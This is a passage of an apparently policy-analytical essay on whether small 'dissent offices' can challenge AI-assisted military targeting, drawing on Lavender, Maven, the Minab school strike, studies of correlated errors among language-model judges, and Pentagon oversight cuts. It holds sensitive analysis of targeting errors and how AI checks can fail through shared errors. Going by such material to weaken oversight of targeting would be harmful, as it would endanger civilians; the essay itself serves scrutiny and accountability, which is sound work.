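The pattern persists in the most capable recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, three such judges provide only as much evidence as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Buying the challenger from another company would not solve this, because the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software testing, recommends measuring independence directly and repeating the measurement after every model update.

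Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the smaller models were right only 66 per cent of the time. The table applies these averages to 1,000 yes-or-no judgments by a frontier model that gets 80 of them wrong. The challenger objects whenever it reaches the opposite answer.

| Challenger | Errors it objects to, out of 80 | Correct judgments it objects to, out of 920 | Objections that are right |
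|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 74 | 74 | 1 in 2 |
| Another frontier model | 32 | 32 | 1 in 2 |
| Smaller open-weight model | 44 | 304 | 1 in 8 |

The smaller model finds 12 more errors than the second frontier model but also raises 272 more false objections. An army would have to measure its own rates on cases with known answers, though it would probably face a similar choice between missing more errors and reading more false objections.

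Using many models does not remove the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from different small models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Voting can also be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the best single model.

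But a dissent office doesn't need a majority. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model was right, so when the best model was wrong, at least one other was right about five times in six. An office could treat any disagreement as a reason to look again, although it wouldn't know in advance which model to believe, and 15 challengers would raise many false objections.

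There would still be cases in which no model objected. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but it is a reason not to treat unanimous machine approval as proof.

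For estimates, a human challenger may be more independent than a second model. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, but later results from Hossain and colleagues give little reason to expect newer ones to be independent.

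None of these studies used military targets, and their figures do not transfer directly to Lavender, which does not appear to be a language model. A language model might well avoid Lavender's statistical mistakes, but if both used the same wrong phone record, they could reach the same wrong conclusion. Shared training is a more immediate concern in Maven, through which, according to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude in Iran. A second language model would be a poor independent check on that work unless it had other information. The search program has an advantage because it can compare an entry with evidence the nomination did not use, such as an outside map or a newer image.

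### A thousand objections a day

People would still have to review a model's objections, even if they were accurate. If the model wrote 1,000 a day and a person needed five minutes to read each one and check its facts, the work would take 83 hours, or more than ten people's working days. Human attention would again be the limit, as it was for the nominations.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* proposes that moderate challenge improves a group's decisions and makes its members want more of it, while too much challenge overloads them, so they use the tool less and make worse decisions. This is a hypothesis, not a measured result, but it is easy to imagine this happening in a targeting unit. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept" on one nomination after another could just as easily learn to dismiss the machine's objections.

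A dissent office could reduce its reading by ranking objections by how much they would help. The software in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues scored each possible message this way, from 0 to 100, and sent one only if the score was above 70. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 nominations are wrong and the office can read 50 objections. A random 50 would include objections to about five of the wrong nominations. If ranking put objections to 30 of them in the top 50, the office would find six times as many, though 70 would remain.

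The office would need to know that the ranking was good. It could reserve ten of its 50 places for objections chosen at random from the rest of the list. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the software consistently gave low scores to one kind of serious error. The cut-off would also be another threshold to set and dispute. Córdova and colleagues chose theirs with a scoring guide and pilot conversations, and suggest that later systems use a method better supported by evidence. For targets, ranking objections by facts that a person can check, such as a contradictory second source, would be safer than ranking them by how persuasive the model's paragraph sounds.

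The other solution is to let an objection block a strike until somebody answers it, so that an unread objection delays the attack. But if every objection did this, the smaller model in the table would hold up a third of the correct cases, and commanders would soon demand a less sensitive challenger. They might accept automatic holds for a few simple faults, such as when a site is near a mapped school and nobody has verified the site's record for five years. The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional American procedure in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A flag for such faults could make vetting compulsory. In the earlier example, the school rule would hold 125 of the 12,000 sites, which one reviewer could clear in about three weeks before a planned campaign.

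## Whether wrong targets share causes

The dispute over dissent offices depends on how many wrong targets share a cause. For example, a rule that holds every old record near a school will prevent many wrongful strikes only if many wrong targets come from old records. A shared error, such as one caused by an out-of-date register, affects many nominations, while an isolated error, such as a clerk's slip in a house number, affects only one. One successful challenge to the generating system can remove a shared error from the whole target bank, but an isolated error stays there until somebody examines the case.

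If most wrong targets are isolated errors, the people who think target banks are too large for a dissent office to challenge effectively are largely right, and an army that wants fewer errors needs more analysts. But if a few causes account for most of the errors, a small office could achieve more with one paper on those causes than many analysts could by reading target files.

### What one correction can remove

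Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. Suppose 10 per cent of them, or 3,700, were wrongly marked. If 60 per cent of those errors had the same cause, correcting it would remove 2,220 and leave 1,480. An office that then reviewed a random 2 per cent of the remaining files would find about 30 of those. To find 2,220 errors by random review alone, it would have to read about 22,200 files, which would take about 44 working years at four hours per file.

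The 60 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of wrong entries with one cause | Removed by one correction | Found by reviewing 2% of the rest | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 67 | 3,263 |
| 60% | 2,220 | 30 | 1,450 |
| 90% | 3,330 | 7 | 363 |

The correction may also remove genuine targets. Suppose the shared cause is a set of old phone records, and 6,000 of the 37,000 people would fall below the threshold without them. Those 6,000 include the 2,220 wrong entries, but also 3,780 real fighters, about one in nine of all the fighters on the list. A commander could reasonably object to losing them. The office could instead ask the army to suspend all 6,000 and recheck them. At an hour per file, twelve analysts could finish in about three months. They would find that 37 per cent of the files were wrong, compared with 10 per cent in a random sample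 of the whole list.

It isn't always obvious whether errors share a cause. Many come from carelessness, but an order to be more careful won't remove them, so it is more useful to ask whether one change to the data, definition, threshold or working rules would stop many of the errors, and how many correct nominations it would also stop. In the earlier threshold example, restoring the strict threshold would remove 19,400 wrong names but also 3,000 fighters.

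### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

The 10 per cent in the example comes from Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent. The public knows that figure only through anonymous officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham for his investigation in +972 and Local Call. They said the army's own intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. They also said the army approved wide use of the system's lists about two weeks into the war.

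Several hundred people are enough for a fair estimate of an error rate if the checkers could reliably find out who each person was. It is not publicly known what they compared the names with, and it may have been the same phone data the scores were based on.

The figure is also only the share of marked people who had a tie to Hamas, so it does not measure how many fighters the system missed. It applies to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample, and officers said the threshold kept changing. It does not cover what happened later in an attack, such as whether the man was at home or how many relatives died with him.

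The word "affiliated" may matter most, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a person could work for it without fighting. Suppose the sample contained 400 people, the checkers passed 360, and 40 of those 360 were police or rescue workers. Counting only fighters as correct would lower the accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent and raise the number of errors from 40 to 80. Half of those errors would come from a single decision about whom to count. The test would not reveal those 40, because the checkers would have made the same decision.

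### Police, rescue workers and second-hand phones

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people whose communications resembled those of known militants, including police, civil defence workers (Gaza's rescue and fire crews), relatives of militants, and people who had a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. The second and third columns below are partly inference, since the army has published nothing about the causes of these errors.

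| Group | Likely source of the error | One change that might help | Genuine targets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and civil defence workers | Training examples that included such people | Remove them from the examples and retrain | Fighters whose phone habits resemble theirs |
| Relatives of militants | Frequent contact with a militant | Give family contact less weight | Fighters from the same families |
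| People with a militant's name | Staff or software joined two people's records | Require a second identifier, such as a birth date | Fighters with incomplete records |
| People with a militant's old phone | The number is still tied to its former owner | Require recent confirmation of who uses the phone | Fighters whose phones nobody can confirm |

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in its training examples. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the whole population. If he is right, that choice affected everyone in Gaza whose phone habits resembled a civil defence worker's. No analyst reading a single file would have seen the choice, but a dissent office could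 have disputed it in one page.

The police are a harder case because people disagree about whether listing them as targets is an error. Israel has argued in past wars that Gaza's police were part of Hamas's fighting forces, while UN investigators and human rights groups have treated most of them as civilians. An army that holds Israel's view would not record a policeman on the list as a mistake, so the number of errors depends on who counts them. The disagreement is about a definition, so it is well within a dissent office's competence.

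Another of Abraham's sources said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone unconnected with him. This is the closest thing to a public breakdown of Lavender's errors by cause, but it is one officer's impression. It is evidence both for and against a shared cause. All these mistakes arise in the same way, so a rule requiring fresh proof of who holds the phone would prevent many of them. But each phone changed hands for its own reasons, and someone would still have to find the proof for each person on the list. The rule would also delay a great many correct nominations, because fighters change phones too.

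The two sources may be consistent. An officer who accepted the broad definition of an operative would not have counted a rescue worker as a mistake, so errors involving phones would make up a larger share of the mistakes he did count.

### The strike on the Minab school

Lavender's errors are known only through testimony. The best-documented wrong target of recent years is the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. American missiles hit it on the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. According to Livingstone, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader.

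Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 teachers, though 168 may be the total number of dead rather than the number of children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, relays a total of 168 from Iran's Press TV, including 123 children between 7 and 12. In March, when the US government had confirmed no figures, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the toll because only the Iranian authorities had supplied numbers.

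The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security reports that fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire, and that the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of one hitting the neighbouring base that day. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images and videos that a precision strike damaged the school at about the time of the attacks on the base, so it does not seem to have been a stray hit.

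### What the inquiries have found

Within a week, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school, although they had not finished their work, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault and raised the possibility of outdated targeting data, according to an American official and another person familiar with the targeting, cited in a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* adds that planners had meant to hit the nearby IRGC facility. Precise missiles could still have hit the school if outdated records treated it as part of that facility.

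The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

A second, more technical review stalled. After a strike, the military assesses battle damage in three phases, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually conducts the third. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) cites a July CNN report that the first two phases had taken less than a week and had confirmed American responsibility. According to that report, the Pentagon had never authorised the third phase, which would have looked for the specific factors behind the mistake. One of CNN's sources said Central Command had stopped anyone from looking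 into the matter. KEYT, an American television station that carried CNN's text, also mentions "broader gaps" in the Pentagon's targeting database that appear to have contributed directly to the strike.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which conducted the main independent inquiry, reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and this failure "went beyond negligence". Zee News reports that the mission called the attack indiscriminate, and that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The mission's conclusion is about the failure to verify the target and does not identify the record or rule that led planners to the building.

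The officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to the Los Angeles Times spoke of an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each. The officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. It had not been published by late November. On 22 November, according to Sputnik, Iran announced legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

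The Pentagon still says its investigation is continuing, and it has not publicly identified a cause. Nearly everything known about how the school got onto the list comes from anonymous officials who spoke to a few news organisations. Many other outlets repeat those accounts, which makes them look better confirmed than they are.

### Whether AI played a part

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to the kind of human mistake common in war. By September, people involved in the internal inquiry were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Both statements could be true, because they may refer to different steps.

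No public evidence suggests that software mistook the school for a base. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site was already labelled as an IRGC facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how well each target served the operation's aims, but before this attack Maven did much of that work in minutes.

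Maven may therefore have helped a wrong record reach the front of the queue. It is harder to tell whether this made a difference, since the IRGC's navy was already high on Central Command's list and planners working by hand from the same record could have chosen the same building. Some staff also expected the software to flag stale information, although the officials could not explain why, and this may have made them less careful. To show that AI contributed this way, an investigator would need to know which checks those staff skipped and whether they would have done them without Maven.

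Straight Arrow News says the old intelligence came from two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and its planned successor, MARS, which the outlet describes as AI-powered. But nobody has reported that AI in MARS altered the Minab record or should have caught the mistake.

### One old record or many

The school may have been mislabelled because one entry was neglected, or because a rule left many entries out of date. CNN's July reporting, which Aydogan relays, supports the second explanation, because staff had left fixed sites in general until last. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a detailed Romanian account of the same reporting, adds that analysts were rushing to update information on thousands of targets before the war and did not finish.

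Antena 3 also reports that a target the platform flagged for old information could join the list only if a senior officer approved it. It is not publicly known whether officers approved such targets one at a time or in batches. If someone approved a long list at once, that decision was a shared cause for every target on it. If an officer considered the Minab record separately and judged it good enough, the approval may have been an isolated mistake.

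Even so, a ten-year-old record of a naval base may still be accurate, because bases seldom move. The wall and the separate entrance were changes specific to Minab, and no public source reports how many other old records led to strikes on the wrong building. The UN mission condemned another American attack on the same day, but that alone does not show that the two attacks had a common cause.

The satellite images raise a similar doubt about whether the error was isolated. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the wall and the football pitch were there by 2018, so an image from 2019 should have shown a school to anyone looking for one. The image may have been older than reported or too poor to show such details, or staff may have looked only for signs that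 the base was still there. A bad image would be an isolated error, but if staff usually confirmed the base without checking what else was on the site, the same error could have occurred at any base that a town had grown around.

Suppose 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets were fixed sites with old records. If twelve of them had changed use, a rule requiring a recent image of every fixed site would have caught all twelve and delayed 588 sound targets. If the school was the only one, the rule would have delayed 599 sound targets to catch it, which might still be reasonable to save more than 150 lives. A dissent office that opened 20 of the 1,000 files at random would have had a one in 50 chance of opening the school's file.

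The analyst who wrote the 2019 note found this error by examining the case, as defenders of case-level review would want. But the clearest shared fault in the reported story is the missing link between the analyst's system and the main database, which could have kept planners from seeing any of the other notes in that system. It is unknown how many of those notes described a school or a clinic.

The evidence so far therefore supports a rule that left many records old more strongly than a single neglected file. It does not show that many of those records were wrong. A person familiar with Palantir's new checking tools told the Los Angeles Times that the tools had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that other records had problems too.

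### A count of errors by cause

A published breakdown of wrong nominations by cause would settle most of this question. For each one, it would record where the mistake entered, which single change would have prevented it, and how many sound nominations that change would also have removed. It would have to include mistakes that analysts or lawyers caught before a strike, since these probably far outnumber wrongful strikes. No armed force is known to have published anything like it, and studies of civilian harm, such as the one on Somalia, count deaths but cannot trace most of them to a cause.

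A breakdown of wrong targets by cause would have to start from an independent check of a random sample of nominations. The errors an army already knows about would not be enough, because some kinds are much easier to discover than others. A destroyed school attracts journalists, satellite analysts and the UN. If the army kills a taxi driver whom it wrongly rated as a fighter, it may record him as a fighter, and the error never enters the count.

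Israel may already hold a small version of this. If the reported sample of Lavender's output contained 400 people, the checkers found about 40 who did not belong on the list. Sorting those 40 files by cause would take a few days. If 24 of them shared a cause, that would match the 60 per cent in the example. A split based on 40 cases would be rough, though, and the checkers' definition of an operative would need a separate challenge.

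For the American campaign, the most useful step would be to recheck every first-day target that had a ten-year-old record and publish how many had changed use. The Minab report, if released, could explain one case. According to The Straits Times, a provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of other civilian-harm investigations. Those could be more useful than the Minab report alone, because readers could check whether the same fault appears in more than one strike.

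## Whether a small office can see inside the system

An army that has checked a sample of Lavender's names could sort the errors by cause in a few days. A dissent office could do the same only if it were given the files and its staff understood them. The office may have too few people or too little technical skill, it may lack access to the data and code, or nobody may be able to explain the model. A commander can end a staff shortage with an order, but can't make an opaque model understandable that way.

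### Staff

Trager thinks the information age is widening the gap in size and skill between the review department and the units it reviews. This is an insider's judgment, and she gives no staff numbers.

At least 32 companies were working on Maven by March 2026, and in 2024 US Central Command's version combined 179 data feeds. A reviewer who spent a week on each feed would need about three and a half years to review them all. But an office that knew how many nominations depended on each feed could start with the few that mattered most.

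The American body best placed for such work is the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved its staff and ended all its contractor support, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). His May 2025 order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He justified the cut by saying an internal review had found redundant work. The office oversees 268 systems, nearly six per staff member. Toh and Ayoub, who want the office to expand, expect the cuts to make it harder to verify whether vendors and the armed services are testing their systems properly.

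The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian casualties, lost even more. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a new report cited by The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Nine people still worked at the centre, although Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* says Hegseth "shuttered" it. Congress wrote the centre into law in 2022, so he can shrink it but cannot abolish it without Congress.

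Losing the database may be worse for a dissent office than losing the posts. A reviewer looking for shared causes would start with records of past harm, and rehiring 31 people will not restore those records if they are gone.

### Technical skill

A reviewer can suspect some faults in a targeting system without much technical skill. In 2021 the Air Force tested a target recognition system that correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time. As Toh and Ayoub explain, the test footage came from a different perspective than the footage the system had learned from. The test required engineers, but any reviewer could have asked where the training footage came from. Maven's results with tanks are just as easy to understand. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow, compared with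 84 per cent for soldiers. The software has changed since then, but a reviewer could still ask how it performs in bad weather.

Other faults, such as training data that already contain the answer, are hard to spot without someone who has built models. Trager cites a 2018 proposal by an Israeli reserve officer for an "information intelligence officer" trained in computing, quantitative thinking and statistics. Reviewers could question such officers in the research units, and the department could also recruit one or two of its own.

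The Pentagon has had the same shortage. In 2022 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, reviewed how contractors were following the department's principles for responsible AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. A few intelligence officers in a dissent office would be unlikely to do better without specialist help.

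Trager suggests that the department draw on experts outside the intelligence services. Without seeing any secret file, a telecommunications researcher could explain how displaced families share phones, and that might be enough to cast doubt on a sign the army relies on to identify targets. But outside experts could not check the actual target nominations.

The commander who receives a challenge has to understand it too. In a legal article about facial recognition in Gaza, Andersin (2025) concludes that commanders need better technical knowledge of the AI systems that support their decisions. Until they have it, an office would do well to write "this rule adds six wrong names for every fighter" instead of reporting the model's false positive rate.

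### Access to data and code

In Israel the organisational barrier to access looks low. The review department and Unit 8200, which reportedly set Lavender's criteria, both belong to Aman, so the head of Aman could order the unit to open its files to the department. The CIA's Red Cell would have to ask the Pentagon, which runs Maven, for access.

Even a reviewer inside the Pentagon might have had to ask two organisations about Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, produced Maven's computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text-based functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over all oversight of the platform, which should at least make it clearer whom to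 ask.

The testing office has the broadest formal access. Under section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, its director may see all records and data in the Defense Department that he considers necessary for his duties. He may also send observers to operational tests and give his views directly to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval. A dissent office would want these powers, but the director's duties concern whether equipment works for its users in realistic combat conditions, not whether the army has defined its enemy correctly. The law also refers to records in the department, which may not include code that a contractor never handed over.

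Toh and Ayoub warn that the military may be unable to test or secure a system properly when the vendor keeps ownership of key parts. In the 2022 review, contractors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked from the worksheets they had to complete. In September 2025 an Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. It described a "black box" in which the Army could not control what users did or saw. The problems concerned security rather than targeting, and the Army says it dealt with them immediately. But an army that cannot see what its users are doing would also struggle to give a reviewer a reliable log.

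Ownership of Maven may be less of an obstacle, because the Pentagon does not need to own the whole platform for a reviewer to examine how it chooses targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project in its early years, worked on the principle that the vendor owned the platform and the customer owned the configurations on top, according to a 2026 book by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Madeline Hart. If those configurations include the thresholds and target definitions, the government already owns most of what a system-level challenge would dispute. Sankar has an interest in making the arrangement look fair, so a reviewer should check the contract. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs for auditing. The Pentagon would have more bargaining power before signing a contract than after its forces depended on the software.

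### Models that change during a review

Maven can change faster than an office can review it. Its capabilities changed 62 times in ten months of use in Europe, or about once every five days, according to a 2024 video from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At that rate, the software would change 14 times during the ten weeks one person needs to check a sample of 100 files. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth also asked for the latest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release.

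The military may even replace a model while it is being reviewed. Central Command was using Claude in Maven at the start of the Iran war. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and within days it ordered the military to phase out the company's products over six months. Sankar said in October that Maven was using models from xAI and OpenAI, among others. A study of Claude's mistakes that began in January might have been obsolete by the time anyone read it.

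Most of those 62 changes probably did not affect who or what the system nominated, and the definition of a target can stay the same through many software versions. The office could also keep the files it has already checked and have technicians run each new version on them. Suppose 52 of its 100 files were wrong nominations. If the new version still nominates 49 of those 52, the office knows within an afternoon that its old objection still applies. If it nominates only ten, the army has fixed much of the problem. The old files would not reveal new kinds of error, so the office should add a few from each new list. It should also keep its selection secret so that developers cannot tune the software to pass.

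NGA's process for accrediting AI models could help with this. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that typically describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. By then it had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. A small office could read a model card in an hour and use it to choose its questions. But NGA wrote the criteria and applied them to its own model, so an outside reviewer would still have reason to repeat some of the tests.

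US policy is expanding the testing of military systems while also making testing requirements easier to waive. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* says that the testing office has begun building the capacity to continuously test systems that change after purchase, and that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a framework for testing and overseeing models. Scale AI has a commercial interest because it supplies language models to the Pentagon, which also relied on it to develop a framework for testing such models, according to Toh and Ayoub. Tom's Hardware reports that Hegseth's January memo treats testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The Nation (2026) objects that the memo puts speed first and offers no real guidance on ensuring that forces follow the laws of armed conflict.

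### Opacity and the reason for one nomination

Avner Gvaryahu is a former executive director of Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that publishes soldiers' testimony. He argued in 2026 that Lavender should not be used on people because an operator cannot know why it marked a particular person.

His argument does not depend on a high error rate. Even if Lavender is right nine times in ten, an operator who approves a name has reason to trust the list as a whole but no reason specific to the man named. The score does not show whether he is one of the errors. A specialist quoted in The Spokesman-Review similarly says such systems create an "illusion of certainty" by turning correlation into action without always having the context.

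The Israeli army denied in a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Fortune (2024), that it uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". If Lavender only brings together reports that analysts then read, an operator can find the reasons for choosing a target in those reports. But Unit 8200's own head of AI has described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial unless he meant a different tool.

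Defenders of Lavender could also say that a score is only a lead. If an analyst then finds an intercept in which the man gives orders to fighters, the operator has a reason to consider him a fighter and does not need to know how Lavender found him. This answers Gvaryahu for that man, but not in cases where the score is the main evidence. According to press investigations that Toh and Ayoub cite, some analysts accepted Lavender's recommendations without corroboration, while others relied on one piece of intelligence from a human source instead of the customary two.

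Trager gave a different answer in a chapter published three years before Gvaryahu's argument. Even when an output is hard to dispute, reviewers can still examine the data, the signatures and sometimes how analysts interpreted the results.

The American programme SKYNET shows how much a reviewer can learn from the list of signs a system uses. It used phone locations and other metadata from Pakistan to flag terrorism suspects. Toh and Ayoub report that it misidentified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled for work to regions with known terrorist activity, and the US government put him on a watch list. Reporters and aid workers often make such journeys, so a reviewer who had seen only the list of signs could have predicted the mistake without understanding the model.

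This works less well if the algorithm chooses its own signs, because there may be no list to read. The office would then have to experiment. Technicians could run 1,000 stored files twice, once with each man's changes of address and once without. If 300 men fell below the threshold in the second run, those nominations would depend on the address data. If only 20 did, addresses might still matter, because people who move often may also change phones often, and the model could be getting almost the same information from the phone data. The technicians would need to remove both to find out.

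Experiments show how a system behaves only under the conditions someone thought to test. Human Rights Watch writes that formal methods and simulations can assess military AI only partially, and that opacity further limits reliable evaluation. An office should therefore report which conditions it tested, and not certify a system as sound because it passed those tests.

Trager's reply shows that an office can still challenge the system as a whole, but it leaves most of Gvaryahu's objection unanswered. An office might prove that 30 per cent of a list is wrong and that old phone records cause half of the errors, but the operator looking at the next name would still not know whether that man was listed by mistake. If the army accepted that nobody should be killed on the basis of an unexplained score, it would have to require separate evidence for each person or stop using the system on people,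 and a devil's advocate paper could argue for either.

### Intelligence with no human author

Maven was to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This seems to mean that no person would have worked on the intelligence, which would leave reviewers with no analyst to question. The article attributes the plan to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth and describes him as NGA's director in March 2026, but he had left that post in November 2025.

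The practice had begun at least a year before the supposed start. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that NGA was already circulating such products, including at the highest levels of the US government. Whitworth's remark that "no human hands" took part, which Tom's Hardware links to the 2026 plan, comes from that earlier speech and describes products that already existed. The June 2026 date may therefore have referred to a wider rollout through Maven, though no public record confirms that one took place. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Whitworth's successor promised a "blueprint" for making NGA an "AI first organization", including its AI governance. By then Feinberg had ordered Maven's oversight moved to another office, so NGA may no longer have controlled the rollout.

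NGA labels these products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or both, and software fills it in. Whitworth said he wanted commanders to know this so they could ask further questions. He also said that in fields such as targeting and warning, a human might need to double-check the model.

A dissent office could use the labels to compare how often machine-made and human-made products turn out to be wrong. To trace a bad product to the software that made it and ask what else that version had produced, a reviewer would also need the model's version and known error rate. Whitworth mentioned neither, and NGA has not published the label's full text.

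### The least access that would be enough

Access to only the following would probably be enough for most system-level challenges a dissent office might want to make.

| Access | What the office could do with it |
|---|---|
| The written definition of a target and any list of signs | Predict which civilians would look like fighters |
| A dated log of changes to data, thresholds and models, with who approved them | Find the decision to dispute and the person to address |
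| A random sample of nominations, including rejected ones and cases just below the threshold | Estimate the error rate and sort errors by cause |
| Evidence that did not contribute to the score | Check the sample independently |
| Test runs on a saved copy of the system | Count the nominations that depend on one source or rule |

The office would not need the system's source code. Technicians in the producing unit could run the tests and hand over the results, as long as the office chose the tests and could watch some of them. This would spare a small staff from learning software that may change within days. The office would need an engineer and a statistician to plan the work, alongside people who know the enemy.

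Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which could reveal future strikes and secret sources, so a targeting unit could object to sharing its target list with a dissent office. But the office's reviewers already handle secret intelligence, and the unit could remove the names of sources from most files. The unit would find it harder to justify withholding the definition of a target, which its own analysts need to do their jobs.

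No dissent office is publicly known to have all five kinds of access to a targeting system. Israel's review department may be the closest, because its staff have searched raw intelligence before, as Ben-Ari did when he looked for Arafat's order. But no public account describes the department examining Lavender's thresholds or definitions, or the Red Cell examining Maven. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names, and the head of Aman could have ordered them to share it with the review department.

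## Whether a challenge changes what is struck

A dissent office can have full access to a system, find a real fault in it and still change nothing, because the people in charge may not act on its findings. There is no public record of what happened to an objection to a machine-generated target bank. There are such records for objections to intelligence estimates, and the most important recent case comes from Aman's review department.

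### The warnings of September 2023

In September 2023 most of Israel's political and military leaders believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the review department disputed this four times within a week, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report.

| Date | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
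| 21 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
| 26 September | Second written note | The same |
| 26 September | Speech | The intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment session |
| 27 September | Presentation | A weekly debate before the head of Aman |

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the strategic situation changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Hamas attacked ten days after his last presentation.

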